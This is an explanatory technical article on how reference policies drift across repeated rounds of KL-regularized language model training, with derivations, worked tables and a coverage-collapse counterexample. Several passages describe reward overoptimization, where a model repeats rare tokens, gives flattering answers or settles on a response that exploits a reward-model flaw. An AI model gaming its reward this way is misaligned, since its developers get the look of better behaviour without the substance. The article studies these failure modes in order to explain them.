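# Reference policy drift across iterative rounds of language model training

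## What a reference policy is and how it comes to move

A reference policy is a copy of a language model that developers set aside during training as a standard of comparison. The word *policy* comes from reinforcement learning and here means a model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, given a prompt. During training, a penalty discourages the working model from assigning probabilities very different from the copy's. In the classic arrangement, the copy stays frozen throughout. Many newer methods replace or update it during training, so each round ties the model to the result of the previous round instead of to the original. Reference policy drift is the resulting movement of the reference away from the original model. Small changes in each round can add up to a large one.

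### From imitation to preference

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, across a vast body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting model does little except continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was" gave the right name and then continued with fragments of old news and calendar facts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses, after which it answers questions instead of extending them.

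Preference training comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that later work followed. The team, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for fine-tuning GPT-3 and then ranked model outputs on 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which response the labelers would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model to earn high scores from the reward model.

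The objective for that last step has two parts:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π samples, r the reward and π_ref the reference policy, also called the anchor. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

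KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all y of π(y | x) · ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, a plain one and a flattering one. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training has moved the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, so the measure is not symmetric. If the reward model scores the flattering response 1 and the plain one 0, the move raises expected reward by 0.4 and adds a penalty of 0.51β, so it gives a net gain only if β is below about 0.78.

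Training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, even when the reward rises, because the reward model only approximates the quality it is meant to measure. Its score is the proxy reward, and the quality itself is the true reward. Under enough optimization, the proxy can keep rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

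In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues made early use of the penalty, with a pretrained GPT-2 as the anchor. They meant it to preserve variety, keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and keep text coherent and on topic when labelers were judging only its style. In a test with an artificial reward for cheerful text, policies that moved further from the original earned more reward but wrote less naturally. When trained on human judgments, their summarizers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

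The reference enters the three most common training methods at different points:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is a general reinforcement learning method; its RLHF version subtracts β · ln(π/π_ref) from the reward at every token.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs no separate reward model: it trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and its loss compares how far each has gained or lost probability relative to the reference.
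- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to one prompt, grades each against the group's average, and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's loss from the closed-form solution of the KL-regularized objective used in RLHF. The choice of reference therefore matters just as much in DPO, even though its loss has no explicit KL term.

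### Why the original reference is a link to people

The original reference is the reference policy at the start of the first round. It is usually a checkpoint from right after SFT, as Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*. It learned its probabilities from human text and then, in the InstructGPT recipe, from human demonstrations. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), such a model encodes fluency, instruction following and a prior over reasonable responses.

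The KL penalty turns this into a restraint. A response that people hardly ever write has a tiny probability under the reference, so the penalty for making it likely is large. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in two adds about 6.2 nats of KL divergence, twelve times as much as the move in the example above. The restraint also applies on prompts where no labeler ever compared two answers, which is the main reason it matters which copy the penalty uses.

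The link is indirect, though. A pretrained model imitates its data imperfectly, and the data contain plenty that nobody would want to preserve. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about without asserting it half the time. Penalizing divergence from the reference does not protect against faults the reference already has. The link also depends on a small number of people. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values more broadly.

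Fine-tuning data may come from models instead of people. Lambert describes the roughly one million SFT examples behind Tülu 3, an openly documented model, as mostly synthetic, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B among the models that wrote them. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the first fine-tuning set consisted of more than 100,000 samples from an earlier checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning. In such a pipeline, a policy's low divergence from the SFT model is weak evidence that its output is close to human writing, because the SFT model is already some distance from human writing.

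### Three earlier policies, and two kinds of limit

A training run keeps several older versions of the model, and writers use their names loosely. Lambert, in a passage on implementation, puts "reference" in quotation marks for a policy unrelated to the KL penalty. The iterative algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* separates the roles. At the start of each round, it copies the current policy into the reference. At every step within the round, it makes another copy, the "old" policy, and samples the next batch of responses from it. The next round continues training from the weights the last round produced.

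The ratio of new to old probabilities corrects for the batch having been generated by a slightly older policy. The reference supplies the penalty. The policy a round starts from sets only the initial weights and does not appear in the objective. In round one, the starting policy and the reference are normally the same SFT model, which explains much of the confusion between them, but they can differ in later rounds. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, they retrained the reward model 19 times while a single policy kept learning, and they measured the penalty against the same original model throughout. *DeepSeekMath* addresses the same problem, that an old reward model may no longer suffice to supervise the current policy. It also updates the reward model between rounds, but moves the reference in the same step.

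Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, limits how much each update can change the policy by capping the KL divergence between the policy before the update and the policy after it. PPO achieves a similar effect by clipping, so its objective stops increasing once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the reward favors. These limits are meant to keep training stable, since data from one policy is a poor guide to a very different one. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

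After each iteration, however, the new policy becomes the old one and the allowance starts afresh, with nothing keeping track of the total. In the two-response example, the policy moved from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), a divergence of 0.51 nats. If it then moves to (0.1, 0.9), the second step is 0.37 nats, and the two steps sum to 0.88. But the policy is now 1.76 nats from where it started. This is the cumulative divergence, the KL divergence of the current policy from the original reference after all rounds so far.

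In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) distinguish two jobs that the old policy does in PPO: correcting for where the data came from and restraining the update. Different policies can do these jobs. The age of the policy that restrains the update matters because it governs how fast the model can change. A recent anchor therefore limits how fast the model moves, while a permanent one limits how far it can move from the anchor. A reference that developers reset now and then falls between the two, and more frequent resets make it act more like a recent anchor.

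Lambert points out that many PPO and GRPO runs for language models take a single gradient step per batch, so clipping never takes effect and the KL penalty is the main constraint on the policy. There are exceptions, such as DAPO, which takes 16 steps per batch.

### Options for the reference

The default is to keep the reference fixed and tune β. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the usable range of β can be narrow. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers. The SFT model scored 7.57. DPO raised the score to 14.03 at β = 0.1, a common setting, and to 16.25 at 0.01. At 0.005 the score fell to 12.36, and a second model, Tulu 2, degenerated. Keeping the model close to the SFT model can thus limit performance, since training is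 meant to improve on the SFT model, but loosening the constraint slightly too far can lower the score or make the model degenerate.

A reference reset, or hard update, replaces the reference with the current policy, as *DeepSeekMath* does each round and as DeepSeek-R1 did later. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests whether resetting the reference has the same effect as lowering β. One run kept the first reference and divided β by the round number, while the other kept β fixed and reset the reference. The two have the same optimum if every round converges. The shrinking β beat a constant one but did not match resets. The proposed explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model worked well in the previous round, which a smaller β with a distant reference does not ensure.

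Developers can also move the reference gradually. A soft update shifts it part of the way toward the current policy, usually as a moving average of the two models' weights. Hilton and colleagues used such an average for PPO's step limit, and the same arithmetic applies here. With a decay rate of 0.99 per gradient step, the average trails the policy by about 99 steps. Because this lag is constant, it smooths the reference's movement, but the reference still follows the policy wherever it goes.

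Mixing the original model with the current policy keeps the original in the reference permanently. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard practice requires the policy to stay near both the original model and its own latest version, and that the region near both shrinks as the two separate. They apply two KL penalties, one toward each model, and prove that the pair is equivalent to a single penalty toward a weighted geometric average of the two. For example, if the original model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the current policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9, an equally weighted reference gives each 0.5. On 1,000 helpfulness prompts, PPO with both penalties and no clipping won 88.4% of comparisons against the original model, while ordinary PPO won 80.9%. A language model judged the comparisons,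 so any preference it shares with the reward model would have counted as an improvement.

Finally, developers can drop the reference. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits the KL term and takes its reward from a rule-based check of the answer. Such a check leaves less room for overoptimization than a learned reward model. He et al. conclude from the wider literature that whether to use a reference penalty depends on the task.

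Once the reference policy has been updated or removed, the original remains mainly as the starting point for the weights. That starting point may still have some influence. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tended to settle on solutions closer to the starting model than fine-tuning on outside examples did. But each round starts from a new model, so staying close to the start of each round does not limit the total distance from the original. Human judgment can still shape the model through the reward if people keep supplying new comparisons. A reward model trained on old comparisons reflects only judgments of the responses its labelers saw, and an automatic checker uses no labelers at all. Repeated rounds of training are now routine for leading models, and it is unclear what keeps a model aligned with human judgment once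 the reference has moved.

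## How small steps add up when the reference is reset

After a reset, the KL penalty starts again from zero, no matter how far earlier rounds have moved the model. Real training only approximates the optimum of each round's objective, but if we assume every round reaches it exactly, we can use simple algebra to calculate the policy after any number of rounds and its distance from the original reference.

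### The optimum of one round

Take a single prompt, and let π_0(y) be the probability that the original reference gives to response y. One round maximizes E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_0) over all policies π. The solution is

π_1(y) = π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = sum over all y of π_0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each response's original probability grows or shrinks by a factor that depends exponentially on its reward, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that π_1 is the only policy that maximizes the objective. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β · ln[π_1(y)/π_0(y)] + β · ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_1). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π_1, so the objective is highest only at π_1.

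Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior.

### Repeating the round

A reset makes π_1 the reference for round two. With the same reward and the same β, round two applies the same factor again. Writing ∝ for "proportional to", which leaves out the normalizing constant:

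π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 · exp(2r/β)

After k rounds:

π_k ∝ π_0 · exp(kr/β)

A single round from the original reference with coefficient β/k has exactly this optimum. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same optimal policy as one round at β = 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives this equivalence, although its experiments depart from it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reach the same formula in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*.

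In Bayesian terms, training counts the same evidence again after each reset, as if a jury heard one witness ten times and counted ten witnesses. With a fixed reference, further rounds change nothing once training has converged, because the optimum is still π_1.

Some systems move the reference without a separate decision to reset it. Zhang's method is for asynchronous training, in which workers generate responses with slightly outdated checkpoints. It measures the penalty against the checkpoint that produced the data, so the reference advances whenever the workers receive new weights.

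### When the reward changes between rounds

Developers often retrain the reward model between rounds. If round j uses reward r_j, the exponents add:

π_k ∝ π_0 · exp((r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k)/β)

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) calls this the cumulative-reward property and treats it as an advantage. The model trains on preference pairs in stages, and in later stages the preferred answer may have almost no probability under the starting model. A fixed reference then imposes a very large penalty for learning that answer. Updating the reference at each stage splits the move into smaller steps with smaller penalties, though the total distance from the starting model is just as large.

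Older work on reinforcement learning also relies on the sum of all earlier value estimates. When each update penalizes divergence from the previous policy, the current policy depends on the past only through this sum. The algorithm in *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) therefore tries to learn the average of these estimates directly.

The sum also means that an error in an early reward can keep affecting the model after developers fix it. Suppose the first reward model overrates a flattering response by one point, and developers correct the error before round two. With a fixed reference, training to convergence on the corrected reward removes the effect, because the optimum depends only on the current reward. With resets, the odds of the flattering response remain too high by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A later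 reward would have to underrate the response by the same amount to cancel the effect.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same inheritance in iterative DPO, where noisy preferences bias one round's policy and the reference carries the bias into the next objective. It adds that such errors may grow from round to round. The algebra doesn't support this growth, because a single error carries over at a constant size in the log odds. The bias can grow only if later rewards repeat the error or later data depend on it.

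How much repeated errors matter depends on whether they are independent. The sum of k independent errors grows roughly with the square root of k, while a consistent true reward grows with k, so the errors shrink relative to the reward. *StaQ* (2025) examines how errors average out in general reinforcement learning and notes that successive value estimates often come from the same network and overlapping data, which makes their errors correlated. In its tests on simple environments, the averaged error still fell below the latest single error as iterations accumulated. Language model training may benefit less, since successive reward models often share a base model, labelers and old comparisons. If developers never retrain the reward model, its error is identical in every round, and the accumulated error grows as fast as the true reward.

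The reward can change between rounds even if nobody retrains a reward model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that scores a response by its chance of beating another response drawn from a sampling distribution. If that distribution changes with the policy, every round changes the scores, so k rounds are no longer equivalent to one round at β/k.

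### How far k rounds can move the policy

Taking the logarithm of the one-round formula and averaging over π_1 gives the divergence of a single round. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) lists an equivalent identity among its standard results:

KL(π_1 ‖ π_0) = E_π1[r]/β − ln Z

Let R be the range of the reward, its maximum minus its minimum. The average reward is at most the maximum, and ln Z is at least the minimum divided by β. The divergence of one round is therefore at most R/β. Replacing β with β/k gives the bound after k rounds:

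KL(π_k ‖ π_0) ≤ kR/β

The limit on cumulative divergence grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the reward changes between rounds, the limit is instead proportional to the sum of each round's reward range.

A second bound is tighter when the penalty is strong. A quantity confined to a range of width R has variance at most R²/4, so k rounds move the policy at most k²R²/(8β²) nats. This bound is the smaller of the two while kR/β is below 8, so the divergence can grow faster than the number of rounds early on.

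Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, prove a similar linear bound for a different algorithm. The "reset" in their title means starting generation from partial responses in a dataset, not resetting the reference. Their theoretical algorithm penalizes divergence from both the SFT model, with weight λ, and the previous policy. At iteration t, the policy's divergence from the SFT model is at most r_max · (t − 1)/λ at every token position, where rewards range from 0 to r_max.

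Their proof compares each new policy with the current one. The new policy scores at least as well on the objective, so any extra divergence from the SFT model must be offset by higher reward, which can rise by at most r_max per update. The resulting bound on divergence then enters their guarantee for the final policy, in which greater divergence magnifies the effect of reward model errors.

For exact updates, however, their bound is looser than it needs to be. Because the SFT model stays in the objective, each update shrinks the influence of earlier rewards by a constant factor. These shrinking contributions add up to at most r_max/λ, however many iterations follow. With plain resets, earlier rewards never lose weight, so there is no such limit.

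### Ten rounds, worked through

Suppose a prompt allows two responses, A and B. The original reference gives B a probability of 0.01, B's reward is 1 higher than A's, and β = 1. Each round multiplies the odds of B by e, or about 2.72. All divergences below are in nats.

| Round | Probability of B | KL from previous round | Sum of per-round KL | KL from π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | – | – | 0 |
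| 1 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.101 | 0.191 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.123 | 0.314 | 2.093 |
| 6 | 0.803 | 0.095 | 0.409 | 3.203 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.050 | 0.459 | 3.939 |
| 8 | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.481 | 4.315 |
| 9 | 0.988 | 0.008 | 0.489 | 4.484 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.492 | 4.556 |

With a fixed reference at β = 1, the policy would stay where it was after round 1, with B's probability at 0.027. When the reference is reset each round, the model goes from giving B once in a hundred attempts to almost always giving it. No single round moves the policy more than about 0.12 nats, and the ten steps sum to about 0.49 nats, but the final policy is 4.56 nats from the original, more than nine times that sum.

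In the last rounds, the model changes little from one round to the next, but it is very far from the original reference. A developer who watched only the divergence from the previous round would see it fall from 0.123 to 0.003 and might conclude that training had settled down safely.

Keeping a little of the original model in the reference changes where the process stops. He and colleagues use the update π_{t+1} ∝ π_0^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(A/β), where A is the reward minus a baseline and α is the weight on the original model. Repeating this update with the same reward moves the policy toward π_0 · exp(r/(αβ)). With α = 0.1 and β = 1, that limit is the last row of the table, so a 10% weight on the original allows as much drift as ten plain resets, but no more.

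### Why the steps do not add up to the total

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two points is at most the total length of any route between them. KL divergence does not obey this inequality, so the divergences recorded in each round do not give an upper limit on the divergence between the original and final models.

This happens because KL divergence weights each response's change in log probability by how often the new policy gives that response. Round 1 multiplies the probability of B by 2.7, but B is still so rare that the change adds very little to the divergence. By round 10 the policy gives B almost every time, so the increases from every round get nearly full weight in the divergence from π_0, including those that seemed negligible when they happened.

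For exact rounds with a constant reward, the discrepancy has a simple formula:

KL(π_k ‖ π_0) = KL(π_k ‖ π_{k−1}) + KL(π_{k−1} ‖ π_0) + [(k − 1)/β] · (gain in expected reward in round k)

In round 6, the step adds 0.09 nats to the earlier divergence of 2.09. The expected reward rises by 0.203, which adds another 5 × 0.203, or about 1.02 nats, for a total of 3.20. Exact rounds never lower the expected reward, so the reward term is never negative, and the sum of the steps never exceeds the total.

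Taking smaller steps widens the gap between the sum of the step divergences and the total divergence from π_0. Each step's divergence is at most that round's reward gain divided by β, so the sum is at most R/β, however many steps there are. A hundred rounds at β = 10 end at the same policy as the ten rounds in the table, still 4.56 nats from π_0, but their step divergences sum to only about 0.05. A cautious schedule with a strong penalty and many resets would therefore make the drift look smallest in the training log.

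*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that each exact round of iterative DPO brings the policy closer to the optimal policy by at least that round's divergence, where closeness is measured as the divergence of the optimal policy from the current one. Developers can therefore add up the per-round divergences to get a lower bound on total progress toward the optimum. This sum doesn't provide the upper bound that a safety limit on drift would need.

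A weaker triangle inequality does hold for some families of distributions. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026) studies bell-shaped distributions, for which limits on two successive divergences also limit the divergence from start to finish. No such general limit exists for language models, which assign probabilities to discrete texts. Suppose a text has a probability of e^(−10,000) under the original model, which is plausible for a particular text several thousand tokens long. Raising that probability to one in a hundred million gives a divergence of 0.0001 nats, and raising it from there to one in a hundred gives a divergence of 0.13 nats. The divergence from the original is then about 100 nats. Two exact rounds with a bounded reward and a reasonable β cannot produce such a large change, so kR/β is still a valid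 limit even though the sum of the steps is not.

Developers can avoid the problem by measuring the cumulative divergence directly. They need to keep the original weights, sample responses from the current policy, and average the difference between the two models' log probabilities.

### Where the process ends

With a constant reward, repeated rounds eventually leave only the top-reward responses. If response y scores Δ less than the best response, each round multiplies its odds against the best one by exp(−Δ/β), so these odds shrink toward zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the one-round counterpart, that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses the reference supports as β approaches zero. By the β/k equivalence, this result also applies to resets.

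The original reference still shapes this limit in the following ways:

- Responses with equal reward keep their original relative odds, because every round multiplies them by the same factor. If π_0 gives one perfect answer three times as often as another, so does π_k.
- A response with zero probability under π_0 stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero. Chang and colleagues note the same property for their updates.
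- The cumulative divergence never exceeds −ln π_0(top-reward responses), where the probability is the combined probability of all of them. In the example this is −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats, and the policy has covered 4.56 of them by round 10.

The limit is therefore π_0 restricted to the top-reward responses and rescaled. Of all the policies that give only such responses, it is the closest to π_0 in KL divergence. As Korbak and colleagues explain, plain reward maximization also puts all the probability on the highest-reward responses, but nothing in its objective determines how that probability is divided among them.

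The cap offers little protection when top-reward responses start out rare. If their combined probability is one in a million, the cap is 13.8 nats. The cap also does not depend on whether the reward is right. If a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model is the only one with the top score, the exact process ends up producing only that response.

The limit can also lack variety even when it preserves relative odds. If one correct answer is a thousand times as likely as another under the reference, it remains so in the limit. Small differences in reward also become decisive over repeated rounds. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7 in one round and 22,000 in ten. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with weak regularization or equal rewards, the target distribution itself tends to concentrate its probability, even without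 any failure of optimization. Repeated resets weaken the effective regularization, so the same concern applies to them. Korbak and colleagues argue that such a collapse would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a model that gives only its best output no longer shows how uncertain it is.

### How real training departs from the exact result

Any error in a round's log probabilities has the same effect as an error in its reward. It carries over into the next reference and adds to the errors of later rounds. Huang and colleagues therefore warn that sampling and optimization errors compound across iterations.

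Sampling is one source of error. If training draws eight responses to the example prompt in round 1, there is about a 92% chance that none of them is B, in which case the batch contains no direct evidence that B is better. Chance also shifts the odds between equally good responses. With a fixed reference, the penalty pulls those odds back toward their original values. After a reset, the shifted odds become the new baseline, so the shifts can accumulate in a random walk until one of the responses is too rare to be sampled.

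With a pass-or-fail reward, an exact round never lowers the probability of any correct response, but training in practice can lose correct responses. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Across its benchmarks, at the sampling budgets used, more questions were solved only before training than only after it. Luck in sampling can explain individual gains and losses, but it does not readily explain why losses outnumber gains. The comparison does not isolate resets, so it does not show that moving the reference causes the losses.

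Function approximation is a further source of error. The exact solution sets the probability of each response separately, whereas a neural network must produce them all from shared weights. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the consequences in very small bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before. From eight random starting models, KL-regularized training raised the share of valid outputs toward 100%, but variety collapsed and the policy moved away from its target distribution. Other bigram models were much closer to the target, but the one with the lowest forward KL divergence produced only 43% valid outputs on average, so the optimizer had traded resemblance to the target for validity. When this happens within a round, a reset makes the collapsed policy the next reference.

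The rule that a response with zero probability stays at zero describes the ideal update, and real models can sometimes get past it. Neural networks rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, and because the same weights handle every prompt, learning on one prompt can make a good response to another more likely. Zhang shows that improving the policy one token at a time generally leads to a different target from the formula for whole responses, so the β/k equivalence may not hold for such methods.

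A subtler problem is that stopping rounds early weakens the KL penalty. At a reset, the policy and the reference are identical, so the gradient of the penalty is zero, and it grows only as the policy moves away from the reference. If developers reset again after a few small steps, the penalty has had little effect, and training comes close to plain reward maximization. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss of variety under plain reward maximization to the objective itself, not merely to poor exploration or weak regularization. Very frequent resets can therefore change the odds that exact rounds are guaranteed to preserve.

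For their guarantees to hold over a run of T rounds, Huang and colleagues require each new policy to lie within 1/(64 · C · T² · ln(eT)) nats of that round's exact optimum. C measures coverage as the expected number of samples the starting model needs to produce a best response. In the example, C is 100 and T is 10, which gives a tolerance of about 0.0000005 nats per round, thousands of times smaller than the smallest step in the table. With ten times as many rounds, the tolerance would be about 170 times smaller. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may work well with much larger errors, but the theorem would no longer guarantee the result.

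## Why resets can help when the reward is correct

If each round is optimized exactly, k resets lead to the same policy as a single round with a penalty k times weaker. Any benefit of resets under a correct reward must therefore come from how training reaches that policy. Huang and colleagues make the strongest formal case for such a benefit by constructing a problem in which plain policy gradient with a fixed reference needs exponentially many steps, while training with resets needs only polynomially many.

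### Coverage

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses that a model actually produces. Huang and colleagues therefore judge a model by how readily it produces the best ones. For a prompt x, let Y*(x) be the set of responses with the highest reward. The response coverage of a policy π is

C(π) = average over prompts x of 1 / π(Y*(x) | x)

Each term is the expected number of attempts needed to get a best response, so a lower value means better coverage. A perfect model has a value of 1. Hard prompts dominate the average. For example, a model that succeeds half the time on half its prompts and once in a thousand attempts on the rest has a value of 501.

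Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the base model, which here is the original reference, and keeps the one with the highest reward. The probability that it fails to return a best response is at most C/N, so the number of samples it needs is proportional to C and falls as coverage improves. Huang and colleagues look for training algorithms with a comparable guarantee, in which the samples and gradient steps needed grow at most polynomially with the base model's C and the accuracy required. They call such algorithms coverage-preserving.

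### How the best response can disappear while reward rises

Their counterexample has a single prompt. Let ε be the acceptable shortfall from the maximum average reward. The possible responses are:

- a best response with reward 1, which starts with probability 1/6;
- a runner-up with reward 1 − 3ε, which starts with probability 1/3;
- about 1/ε bad responses with reward 0, which share the remaining 1/2.

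The base model's coverage cost is 6, which is very good. The policy has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response. It is trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on. The gradients are exact, so there is no sampling noise.

Each step changes a response's logit in proportion to π(y) · (r(y) − average reward). At the start, the best response and the runner-up both exceed the average reward by about 1/2. The runner-up is twice as likely, so its logit rises about twice as fast, and its growing probability makes its next updates larger. As the runner-up's probability approaches 1, the average reward approaches 1 − 3ε. The best response then exceeds the average by only about 3ε, and its shrinking probability makes its updates smaller still.

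The bad responses also become less likely, and the probability of the best response falls with theirs. Write p, q and b for the probabilities of the best response, the runner-up and all the bad responses together. For very small ε, small steps and no penalty, the difference b/p − b/q stays constant during this phase, at its starting value of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Once the runner-up dominates, b/q is close to zero and b/p is close to 1.5. The best response is then only two-thirds as likely as all the bad responses combined, and its probability keeps falling as theirs does. Average reward rises throughout, because the runner-up is replacing responses that have zero reward.

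The best response's small advantage eventually reverses the trend, but by then that response is so rare that it receives almost no gradient, and the reward stays on a long plateau. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. They prove that it happens in this problem whenever the policy eventually gets and stays within ε of the maximum, at any learning rate up to 0.2 and with either no penalty toward the base model or a constant penalty of any size.

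### Why a penalty toward the base model does not prevent it

To stay within ε, the policy must give the best response a probability of at least 2/3. That response starts half as likely as the runner-up and must end at least twice as likely, so its odds must rise at least fourfold. The optimum of the penalized objective multiplies those odds by exp(3ε/β), so the coefficient β can be at most 3ε/ln 4, or about 2.2ε.

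A penalty that weak does little to protect the best response. KL divergence, measured from the policy to the reference, increases a lot when rare responses become common but only a little when common ones disappear. If the policy stopped producing the best response and kept the others in proportion, the divergence would be −ln(5/6), or 0.18 nats. With a target of ε = 0.01, the penalty would subtract only about 0.004 points from the reward. According to Huang and colleagues, the penalty pulls the policy back significantly only after coverage has become exponentially worse. A much larger β would prevent the collapse but would also keep the policy too close to the base model to reach the target.

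Their explicit constants show how the problem grows as the target tightens. The table uses a learning rate of 0.2.

| Target shortfall ε | Largest usable β | Coverage cost rises to at least | Gradient steps needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0022 | 390 | 680 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00022 | 10 billion | 57 billion |

The theorem gives no useful guarantee at a 1% shortfall, because the coverage term starts at 6. The exponential growth matters only for much stricter targets. The proof also relies on a specially built problem, although Huang and colleagues expect the same failure in realistic training because the problem is so simple.

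### Approximate policy mirror descent

Their remedy is approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), a template that covers many algorithms with reference resets, including stylized versions of those used for DeepSeek, ProRL and Kimi models. With η = 1/β, each round has three steps:

1. Reset the reference to the current policy, π_t.
2. Take as the target the exact optimum for that reference, which is proportional to π_t · exp(ηr).
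3. Train the next policy, π_{t+1}, to approximate the target, then start the next round.

If every round reaches its target, the shortfall from the maximum reward after t rounds is at most

ln(C_base) / (ηt)

The proof for one prompt starts with the log probability of the best responses, which rises in each round by at least η times the shortfall that remains at the end of that round. A probability cannot exceed 1, so these increases sum to at most ln(1/p_0), where p_0 is the starting probability of the best responses. The shortfalls over all rounds therefore sum to at most ln(1/p_0)/η. Reward never falls from one exact round to the next, so the last shortfall is no larger than the average one.

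The number of rounds needed depends on the starting model's coverage only through its logarithm. A starting model that is a thousand times less likely to produce the best response needs only about 6.9/(ηε) more rounds. If each round is solved exactly, the best responses also become more likely every round, which rules out the collapse.

Real training rounds don't hit their targets exactly, but Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds, with ln(2C_base) in place of ln(C_base), if every round meets the tolerance given earlier. An error of δ nats in one round can lower the square root of the best responses' probability by as much as √δ, and these losses add up across rounds. Over T rounds, the error allowed per round must therefore shrink roughly as 1/T². With C_base = 6, β = 1 and a target of 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds, each accurate to about six billionths of a nat.

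Under the same condition, on most prompts, the policy in every round produces a best response at least half as often as the base model does. The guaranteed share of prompts is 1 − 1/(2√ln(eT)), where T is the number of rounds. This share is about 80% for 249 rounds and rises very slowly with T. On the other prompts, the theorem does not rule out a loss of coverage. A tighter tolerance would raise the guaranteed share.

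### Step counts

With resets, each round needs to make only a small improvement, so the penalty strength β can stay large. A large β keeps the policy close to both the reference and the round's target. In the main analysis, the target never gives any response more than about 55 times its probability under the policy in training, so no response with substantial probability under the target can become too rare to recover within the round. Under that condition, a small gradient also means that the policy is nearly optimal for the round. During a coverage collapse, the gradient can be small even when the policy is far from optimal.

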